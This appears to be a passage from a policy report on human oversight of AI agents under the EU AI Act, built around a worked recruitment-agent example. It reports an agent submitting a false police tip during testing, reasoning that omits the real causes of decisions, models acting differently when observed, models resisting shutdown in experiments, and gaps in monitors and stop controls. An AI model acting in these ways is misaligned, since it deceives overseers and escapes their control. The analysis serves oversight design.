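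The best data on agents comes from programming, where developers have been approving agents' actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention over time, which the company calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

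A 97% approval rate could come from careful review, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if that share were harmless. To measure attention, somebody has to plant a request that the user ought to refuse and check whether the user refuses it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

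In the recruitment example, an overseer who pauses the agent to review each tool call would reach the fiftieth request after five applications, about 11 minutes into a 43-hour job. If 1% of the 12,000 tool calls are wrong, an overseer with a 5% detection rate would catch about six of the 120 errors. The comparison is rough because reviewing a shell command is different from reviewing a CV summary. But six may be optimistic, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous and a misread CV looks normal.

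This study should be read with caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live database. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 requests before seeing it, the drop from 17% to 5% partly reflects differences between people rather than fatigue. An independent repeat with recruiters and real CVs would be far more informative for Article 14. Still, the errors would have to be very large for approval of every action to be an effective safeguard. If the true detection rate were three times as high, reviewers would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

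When Claude Code showed the same users a plan for a whole task, they rejected 39% of plans, compared with only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, so 39% is not a detection rate. But it suggests that people engage with a decision when it is substantial and doesn't come up every few seconds. An overseer with 30 hours would probably do more good by studying the scoring rules for each job than by approving tool calls.

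Earlier usage data is consistent with a more favorable explanation of why people turn approvals off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from another Anthropic study that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of that study, the figure was above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may therefore have been replacing constant approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong, which is a reasonable form of oversight that Article 14 allows.

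However, it works best when there is little to watch. The median turn (one stretch of work by the agent) lasted 45 seconds. A developer can follow that much work on a project they know well, but the recruitment run lasts 800 times as long, or 10 hours.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer's skills

Mitchell and colleagues think that giving reviewers more time would not be enough, because reviewing damages the abilities it requires. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared at the rare moment when the machine fails.

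Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen with agents. The overseer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and its current state, which strains memory. When nearly every request is fine, people rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting anything fluently written. Since they no longer do the underlying work, they also lose the knowledge they need to notice a mistake. A personnel officer who has approved recommendations for a year may have read few CVs closely, and a colleague who joined during that year may never have learned to.

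The evidence for these steps varies in quality. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, but cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers who describe the work as stultifying, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

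The developers' shortcuts show that people stop checking, but they may still be able to check. The essay study was about writing, not finding someone else's errors, and lower brain activity while using a tool could simply mean that the tool made the task easier. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test overseers without AI before and after months in the role, and compare them with colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities decline in different workplaces.

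The evidence is therefore stronger for fatigue within a session than for a lasting loss of skill. This matters because an overseer who has forgotten how to read a CV needs practice rather than the break that would help a tired one.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. This difference makes the user's task harder, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have changed how they supervise, although Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition within a single session.

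Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a vendor improves its agent by rewarding it for recommendations that overseers approve. A tired overseer approves anything that is confident and easy to skim, so the agent gradually produces more of that, and the overseer checks even less. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Their remedies include rest breaks, regular work without AI, and having overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's. These are sensible, but they raise the review load. If forming an independent view adds one minute to each two-minute check, the 1,200 applications take 60 hours. Ten-minute breaks every hour cut the overseer's available time from 30 hours to 25. The load is then 2.4, nearly twice what it was. These measures are therefore realistic only if the overseer has fewer applications to check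 or more colleagues to share them with.

One of their suggestions is that the employer could plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the overseer catches. Checking twelve false applications would take only 24 minutes and give at least a rough idea of whether the review is working. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

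### The false police tip in Philadelphia

An overseer who can't keep up with an agent can read its logs later, but that review can also be slow. In 2026 Anthropic took more than two months to find one action that had been in its logs all along.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and claimed it might have information about a real case. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that the message described an invented sighting on a street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything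 or submit anything destructive. None of these instructions clearly prohibited sending a form.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown. It had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and ending with those it considered lower-risk. It told the police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. The police had not known about the tip until then because their system had marked it as spam and no detective had seen it.

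The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic explained that it had notified them once its technical review was complete. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar cases, Anthropic judged that the real-world impact had been minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the impact was minimal largely because of a spam filter in Philadelphia.

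This was an internal test, and no overseer was supposed to approve each submission, so it doesn't show how often agents in normal use would do something similar. It does show that keeping a record is different from reviewing it. The order of Anthropic's search was also defensible, because models that had broken into real companies' systems were a more urgent problem than models filling in web forms.

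A legal duty to report incidents might not have made the search faster. If Article 26(5) of the AI Act had applied here, the company would have had to justify the nine days between finding the tip and telling the police. The 72 days before that are harder to challenge, because the company did not yet know about the tip. Article 26(5) also requires monitoring, but it sets no deadline for reading the logs. For a rejected job applicant, a correction after 72 days would probably come too late, because someone else would have the job.

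### What sampling and escalation miss

Few people who work on agents think that a person should review everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also recommends reviewing actions in batches and using AI to assist the overseer. These measures would make the workload manageable and fit Article 14(3), which ties oversight to risk and context, but some errors would never reach the overseer.

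Random sampling is the simplest version. Suppose the agent holds all its emails while the overseer checks one application in five, at two minutes each. The checks would take eight hours, a load of about 0.3. The sample would include about 21 of the roughly 104 applications that contain an error at that stage, and the other 83 would go through unseen.

Sampling is very good at finding widespread faults. If the agent has misread the requirements for one job and scored 100 applicants wrongly, about 20 of them will be in the sample and the overseer should see the pattern. Sampling is poor at protecting individuals, since the nurse with the misread CV has only a one-in-five chance of being in the sample. No person reviews the decisions on the 960 applicants outside the sample, and those whom the agent rejects could probably invoke Article 22 of the GDPR.

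Escalation is meant to do better by having software pick out the items that need a person. Claude Code's automated check is one example. In tests that Anthropic published when it introduced the feature, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the check, and in the later study with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

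If a similar check worked as well on the recruitment agent as the original did, it would send the overseer about 150 tool calls, which would take about five hours to review. About 100 of those calls would be real errors. About 20 other errors would get through, far fewer than an exhausted human would miss.

This check could not find the misread CV. Anthropic designed it to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's arguments could not lead it to a bad decision. It does not receive what the tools return, which includes both the CV and the faulty summary, so it could not compare them. A recruitment vendor could build a different check that reads both documents, but would first have to recognise misreading as a risk worth checking for.

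The Philadelphia tip got past Anthropic for a similar reason. The company had sorted its tests by risk and put random web tasks near the bottom. An employer might likewise send borderline scores to a reviewer and let clear rejections through. The nurse's score is wrong but clearly low, so the system would treat her rejection as routine.

Reviewing the remaining items by hand might not help much either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of them.

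Very large deployments need AI even for the second stage of review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts after the hacking incidents. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 1,700 hours a year would have needed about 90 years to review them at one minute each. People can still examine the few cases that remain, but they depend on the AI reviewer's judgment about everything it ruled out.

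The Singapore document also suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is reasonable if the evidence comes from the same kind of work. A popular measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, measures how long a task takes a human when an AI system succeeds at it half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that it does not show how long an agent can safely run unattended. The test tasks are fairly clean, and many employers would not accept a 50% success rate. Before reducing its checks, the employer in the example would need someone to read its own applicants' CVs to find out how often the agent misjudges them.

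## The assumption that a person can understand what the system did

An overseer with plenty of time could read everything the recruitment agent produced and still misjudge it. Article 14(4) relies on the overseer's understanding in point (a), on "properly" understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and in point (c), on "correctly" interpreting its output.

Neither point specifies how deep the understanding has to go. AESIA reads point (a) as requiring detailed understanding. For point (c), it recommends counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have changed the result, and language suited to the reader. In one example, a system that decides on social aid must be able to explain to a family why it refused their application and under what conditions it would have accepted. This is fairly easy if the system is a formula with a dozen factors, but much harder if it is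 a language model.

### What happened, why, and whether it was right

In the case of the nurse whose eleven years of experience became eleven months, the overseer might want to know what the agent did with her application, why it gave her a low score, and whether the score was right.

The agent can supply up to three kinds of evidence: a log of its tool calls, a written explanation for the overseer alongside a recommendation, and visible reasoning. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works on a task, before it answers or acts.

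| Evidence | What the agent did | Why it did it | Whether it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes, if it includes what each tool returned | Only the order of the steps | No |
| Written explanation | In part | Gives a reason, which may not be the real one | No |
| Visible reasoning | Only one model's share of the work | Often, but with gaps | Only if it contains an obvious slip |
| The applicant's CV | No | No | Yes, for facts |

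In the nurse's case, the log, the explanation and the reasoning could all be accurate and still not reveal the mistake, because the decision was based on false information.

The accuracy of the stated reasons matters more when every fact is correct but the score depends on something it shouldn't, such as the applicant's name.

### Why a model's reasoning can be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, gives two reasons to expect visible reasoning to be useful. The first is that models need it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of dependent steps does not fit into one pass. The model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does with long division. The second is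 that models often write down their reasoning on easier tasks too, even when they could manage without it. The researchers consider this habit useful but not robust.

Comparing a CV with a job description takes few dependent steps, so the recruitment agent probably writes out its reasoning mostly out of habit rather than because the task requires it. The written reasoning may therefore omit things that affected the score.

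Korbak and colleagues also have a different purpose from Article 14. They propose automated monitors that scan reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, as one safety measure among several. Such a monitor is useful even if it misses some cases, but an overseer who has to interpret one applicant's rejection correctly needs a more complete account of the decision.

Visible reasoning may not remain useful. Training that rewards reasoning for looking tidy or inoffensive could make it less accurate, and some experimental designs let models reason without words. A law requiring providers to show reasoning to overseers would give developers a motive to train it to look good. Korbak and colleagues see a similar risk in showing reasoning to users, but do not recommend for or against it.

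The evidence on visible reasoning is mixed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer), and finds that leading models do well. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer model is better behaved overall. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some models also behave differently when they expect someone to be watching, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it seems.

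### How often the stated reasons omit the real ones

A model's written reasoning can be easy to follow and still leave out what drove the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably mattered, and accurate reasoning would mention it. When Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

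In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A vendor's choice of model could therefore matter a great deal. Training method and model family predicted the results better than model size did.

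Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who sees only the agent's final explanation may be reading the less informative text.

These percentages are rough. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases with three different methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Answering exam questions that contain hints is also very different from recruitment.

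Experiments on hiring are closer to the invented case, and their results are worse. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

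In one scenario, changing the signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its reasoning never cited race or gender in those cases. If the model had mentioned them 5% of the time, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing no mentions in 63 cases. The instruction not to discriminate may have discouraged the model from mentioning race, but a real employer would probably give the same instruction.

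Karvonen and Marks knew which factors to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. In their method, a language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. The software then creates two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reduces it, and compares the decisions:

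effect = acceptance rate with the factor − acceptance rate without it

They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if its effect is too large to be chance and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. By "bias" they mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The hidden effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. For instance, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate rose 4 points when CVs showed stronger Spanish, but the model usually didn't cite this as a reason. The other six models cited Spanish too often to meet the definition.

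If half of the 1,200 applicants had a trait that the agent secretly favoured, and this raised their chance of an interview by 4 percentage points, about 24 of them would get an interview because of it. An overseer could read all 24 explanations and find a sensible reason in each.

Asking for more explanation might not help. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 CVs for Singapore, leaving out names and varying languages, hobbies and activities. Models still favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and prompting them for explanations sometimes appeared to increase the bias. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks found that step-by-step reasoning removed the bias in one setting, but it returned when they added the top-10% instruction. Adding an explanation step can therefore change the agent's decisions as well as describe them.

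Many of the models in these hiring experiments are about a year old or older, and current ones may do better. An employer would have to repeat the tests to find out.

### Why capacities and limitations are hard to state in advance

Point (a) requires the overseer to know what the system does well and badly before anything goes wrong. With people, a few samples of work are often enough to judge this. If a colleague writes a careful assessment of a nurse's career, we assume the colleague can tell months from years. The same inference is unsafe for AI models, which may match or exceed people on one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Researchers call this pattern "jaggedness".

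Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate this with an office vending machine run by Claude. Claude managed the stock well but didn't notice that staff were exploiting its discounts, and it once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices than at the Wall Street Journal. A list of limitations written after the trial at Anthropic would probably have missed the ones that mattered at the Journal.

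Averages cause the same problem in recruitment. Suppose a vendor's manual truthfully states that its agent reads 99% of CVs correctly, which means it misreads 12 out of 1,200. If all 12 are among 60 scanned CVs with two columns, the error rate is 20% for those and zero for the rest, and the overseer does not know which CVs to check. Separate figures for each type of document would be far more useful, but the vendor would first have to think of testing two-column scans.

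Some tasks have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. This makes sense when a hiring system identifies a nurse's years of experience, but less sense when it chooses which of two good nurses gets the last interview.

Other limitations appear only once the employer starts using the system. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% when the prompt included text from a company's careers page. A vendor that tests its agent without the employer's text could honestly report that it had found almost no bias.

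Statements about limitations also go out of date. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used paired CVs to compare 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation. They found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations, and only one model favoured names associated with White applicants. If a vendor replaced an old model but kept the same manual, the overseer might watch for bias in the wrong direction.

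### What the vendor learns from the model's developer

In the example, information about the model that reads the CVs has to pass from its developer to the vendor, then to the employer and then to the overseer, and it can lose detail at each step. Suppose the developer knows that the model confuses months and years in scanned two-column documents. The developer might tell the vendor only that accuracy can fall with low-quality scans. The vendor's manual might then advise customers to check important documents, which doesn't help the overseer decide which CVs to open.

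The AI Act regulates the first of these steps. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act imposes separate duties for the model and the system. Under Article 53(1)(b), the model's developer must give companies that build on it enough information to have a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations.

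Gardhouse and colleagues think these disclosures are too limited to support human oversight. A developer could report that its model performs well on many tasks and add a few general caveats. The vendor would have few procedures for demanding more detail, and the Act's detailed list of disclosures doesn't expressly cover bias. Yet Article 14 requires the vendor to make the system's output interpretable and its failures detectable, which is difficult without knowing in detail how the model behaves.

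The law that postponed Article 14 also strengthened the original provider's duty to cooperate when another company changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must share the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The recruitment vendor instead built a new system from two models, so it would probably still have to rely on Article 53. Outside companies that supply the agent's other tools, such as its email program, may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the vendor would have to get information from them by contract.

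The argument for fuller disclosure is strongest for facts that only the developer knows, such as whether an update changed how the model reads dates. It is weaker for problems nobody has looked for. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise inside a particular agent. A developer that has never tested its model on nurses' CVs has no results to disclose, and the vendor would learn more by checking a few hundred of them itself.

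Even a vendor that finds a fault may be unable to fix it. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5% by editing how open models represented race and gender internally. A vendor that only rents access to a closed model would need the model's developer to make that change.

### What the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

EU data protection law has a more developed standard for explanations, which the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

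CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. The agency gave her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had provided nothing more.

CK challenged this in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. It also included scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

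According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely sending the person the algorithm is not a concise and intelligible enough explanation. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

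The "actually applied" requirement is difficult to meet with a language model. The employer could send a rejected applicant the agent's written explanation, but the hiring experiments suggest that such explanations can omit a factor that changed the decision.

Counterfactuals are more promising. Without knowing how the model works inside, the vendor can change one fact in an application, run it again with the email step switched off, and see whether the result changes. Three variants of every application would take 3,600 extra runs, or 30 hours of running time at 30 seconds each, but would take none of the overseer's time.

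This could work well for the nurse. If the employer told her that three years' experience would have got her an invitation, she would see the mistake at once, because she knows she has eleven. The overseer would have to look that up. However, she has to ask for the explanation, and by then the agent has sent the rejection. Like the SCHUFA judgment, this one interprets the GDPR, not Article 14.

### Whether it is enough to spot a fault

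These standards may be higher than an overseer needs. Bank clerks used credit scores without understanding the formula, and managers supervise staff without access to their thoughts. An overseer may likewise need only enough understanding to notice that something has gone wrong. Point (a) gives this view some support, because it links understanding and monitoring to "detecting and addressing anomalies".

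The reply is largely right about factual errors in the recruitment example. The overseer can catch the misread CV by comparing it with the summary, without knowing why the model misread it. The vendor could make this easier by having each summary quote the CV lines it relies on, and a simple program could check that those lines appear in the CV. The overseer needs only a good log to find a score on the wrong applicant's record.

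The reply works less well for a hidden preference, because no single file contains anything unusual. The fault is visible only across many decisions. Suppose the employer runs all 1,200 applications in two versions, with and without some trait, and the decision changes for 100 of them. In 74 cases the trait helps the applicant, and in 26 it hurts. McNemar's test, the method that Arcuschin and colleagues use, compares the two numbers:

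z = (74 − 26) ÷ √(74 + 26) = 4.8

A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, although anyone who tests many traits needs a stricter threshold. The difference of 48 decisions is 4% of the applications, the same size as the Spanish effect. The overseer could run this test without understanding the model, but somebody would first have to suspect the trait or have software to find it. Article 14 does not expressly require the vendor to supply such a test.

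Point (a) also covers addressing anomalies, which can take more understanding than detecting them. An overseer who finds the nurse's eleven months can correct her record immediately. They then have to decide whether to let the agent continue, which depends on whether the error is isolated or affects every scanned CV. The people most likely to know work for the company that made the reading model, and the overseer may have no way to contact them.

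## The assumption that the system can be stopped

An overseer who finds that the agent has read eleven years as eleven months, and suspects the same fault in other scanned CVs, has good reason to stop the run. Article 14(4)(e) is meant for such cases, and it assumes that one command from one person stops the whole system. But the recruitment agent consists of a program and two models on other companies' servers, and it acts on the employer's mailbox and records. A command to one of these may not reach the others.

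### What the stop clause requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the clause requires a way to intervene in the system's operation "or" to interrupt it. A vendor that can't build a reliable stop could therefore argue that a way to intervene is enough, such as a control that holds back one applicant's email. The clause also sets no limit on how long the system may take to halt.

It is also unclear what "the system" covers. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat linked AI systems as one system if their joint outputs influence a decision. If the same approach applies to Article 14, the stop has to halt both models and the program that connects them. The employer's mail program is ordinary software and probably lies outside the system. It could therefore keep sending emails it had already accepted, even after the agent had halted completely, as the clause requires.

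Perez identifies two other provisions that support the stop clause. Annex IV requires the vendor's technical documentation to assess the oversight measures that the system needs, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe those measures to the employer. Both help before the system is in use, but neither requires anyone to test the stop button in a trial at the employer's office.

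### How much the agent does before it halts

The agent keeps working while the overseer notices a fault, decides what to do and finds the control:

extra tool calls = seconds from fault to halt ÷ seconds per tool call

The recruitment agent makes a tool call every three seconds. If the overseer takes three minutes to notice and act, the agent completes another 60 calls, enough to process six applications and send six emails.

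Three minutes is optimistic because it assumes that the overseer is watching when the fault appears. An overseer who spends two minutes checking each application in turn falls behind an agent that processes one every 30 seconds. If the fault begins with the hundredth application, the agent finishes that application after 50 minutes and the overseer finishes checking it after 200. In the 150 minutes between, the agent completes another 300 applications. A button that stopped the agent 30 seconds sooner would prevent only one of them.

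Vendors can also run several copies of an agent at once. Ten copies working at the same speed would complete 600 calls in three minutes. But if the agent needs approval before it sends anything, calls still finish during the delay, but none of them sends an email.

### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues that a law on stopping has to settle what a person can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator:

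| Question | Escalator | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can a person stop? | The whole machine, immediately | Part of the system, depending on where the command goes |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby, in an emergency | The overseer, the employer, the vendor or a regulator, each within limits |
| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible accident | A pattern in the scores or emails, which may be hard to see |
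| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Mostly the vendor's and the employer's |

Even clear answers don't guarantee that somebody will act. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, and they have the controls, training and authority to do it. Perez cites aviation research that found they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Practice may help. After the fatal accident at Davis station, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the emergency button within about two minutes. One case can't show that the campaign worked, but it gives employers a reason to practice stopping the system with their overseers instead of relying on the manual.

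### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six places where someone could halt a running agent. Different companies usually control these places, and halting the agent at any one of them may not stop everything.

| Place | Who typically controls it | In the recruitment example | What can continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | The two model companies | Other programs carry out instructions the model has already issued |
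| The interfaces to tools | The deployer | The employer, for its mailbox and records | The program retries, uses another tool or finds another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | Probably the vendor's cloud company | Someone, or an automatic process, restarts the program elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's developer | The two model companies | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
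| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Nobody in the example | Existing chips keep working, since current export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | The data centres involved | Equipment elsewhere keeps running, and the power cut may corrupt the logs |

Stopping the system at any of the six places does not undo emails already sent or records already changed (see the next section). Perez found no law that provides for a halt at several of these places at once, and no law in force that names the servers, the processors or the power supply.

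For the recruitment agent, a partial halt in the right place may be enough. Applicants are mainly at risk from the agent's emails and from the scores in the employer's records. If the employer closes the agent's mailbox account, the agent can't submit any more emails through it, even if the program and the models keep running.

It works here because the agent has few tools and the employer owns the important ones. If the vendor had also connected the agent to its own email service, the program might switch to that service when the employer's mailbox stopped responding. Programmers often build in such fallbacks so that a brief network fault doesn't interrupt the work.

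### What a stop command can miss

Closing an account is a blunt method, and most overseers would first try the stop control in the agent's own software. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, such a control must stop tools that are already running, withdraw open requests for approval, halt any helper agents and prevent further requests to the model.

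The program also has to check often enough whether somebody has pressed stop. If it checks once per step, a tool call can still run after the command. Checking before every tool call and every request to the model closes this gap but requires many more checks. The stop mechanism is also difficult to test. One stop test of the harness described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* failed once in ten grouped runs, with no known cause.

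*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls in six open-source frameworks, the ready-made software that many companies use to build agents, including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. These controls imply that an agent will not carry out an action after someone pauses, rejects or cancels it, but none of the six frameworks fully ensured this.

Five of the frameworks let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five the pause held up only the branch of work waiting for approval. Suppose the recruitment agent tries to email one applicant, which needs approval, and to change another applicant's record in the same step. The framework holds the email but changes the record while the overseer is still deciding. An action could also take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, so an overseer who relied on that report would wrongly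 believe that all the work had stopped.

Khan's test programs were minimal and used no AI model, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often they matter. In a further test with real models, actions still got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap never appeared. A vendor should therefore worry more if its agent does several things at once.

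As a remedy, Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action before it happens. It blocked every failure Khan had measured and delayed each change by about a millisecond. It works only if every action goes through it. The recruitment vendor could probably arrange that for ten known tool calls, but a vendor whose agent writes and runs its own code would find it harder.

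### Revoking the agent's access

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, although Perez cautions that the test situations were artificial and do not show how common such resistance is. The recitals to the AI Act partly anticipate the problem, since they refer to built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Perez replies to the worry about resistance by arguing that a model only produces output. A request to send an email has no effect until a conventional program with access to a mailbox carries it out. Anyone who controls that program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account) can revoke them and prevent the action, whatever the model writes. This is a good reply because it replaces a hard question about how a model behaves with a much easier one about who administers an account.

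An AI agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has relayed the concern that stopping such an agent may require action against each sub-agent separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" in which revoking one authorisation also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the sub-agents. The revocation would also determine the legal status of anything the agent attempts afterwards.

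That holds for systems built this way, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that many existing systems are not. Standard revocation methods cancel one named credential. The agent may already have used it to obtain another credential, or to start an operation that will not check the first one again.

Suppose the employer's mail service sends messages in batches every ten minutes and has just accepted 20 emails from the agent. The employer cancels the run, revokes the agent's credentials and sees that the program has closed. Although all three steps have worked, the mail service still sends the emails because it checked the agent's access when it accepted them. To prevent this, the employer would have to clear the mail service's queue.

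Revoking too much access is also a risk. If the agent uses the personnel department's shared mailbox account, revoking that account's access locks out the staff who need to write to the affected applicants. A separate account for the agent avoids this and costs very little.

Credentials that expire quickly limit what the agent can still do if nobody revokes them in time. If the agent's access lasted five minutes unless the employer's software renewed it, the agent could make at most about 100 more calls after the renewals stopped. Work that another service had already accepted would still go ahead.

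Zhu and Wang propose installing a block at every service that could still act and accounting for all work in transit between them. In a small set of simulated tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and after the agent's authority was withdrawn without such a block. Adding the block stopped the action. Their method can find that the agent's authority has ended, that it has not, or that nobody can tell, which is the result when a service fails to answer. It would be useful to show an overseer this last result, since the screen might otherwise show "stopped" just because the program had received no reply. Article 14 doesn't expressly require any confirmation that a stop has worked.

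### Who has the power to stop the agent

The overseer in the example works in the personnel department and probably has no administrator rights over the mailboxes, so they would have to call the IT department to revoke the agent's access. If that took ten minutes, the agent would make another 200 tool calls in the meantime.

Perez finds that the AI Act divides stopping power among four parties, three of them private:

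- The overseer can interrupt the system under Article 14(4)(e), using whatever procedure the vendor has built.
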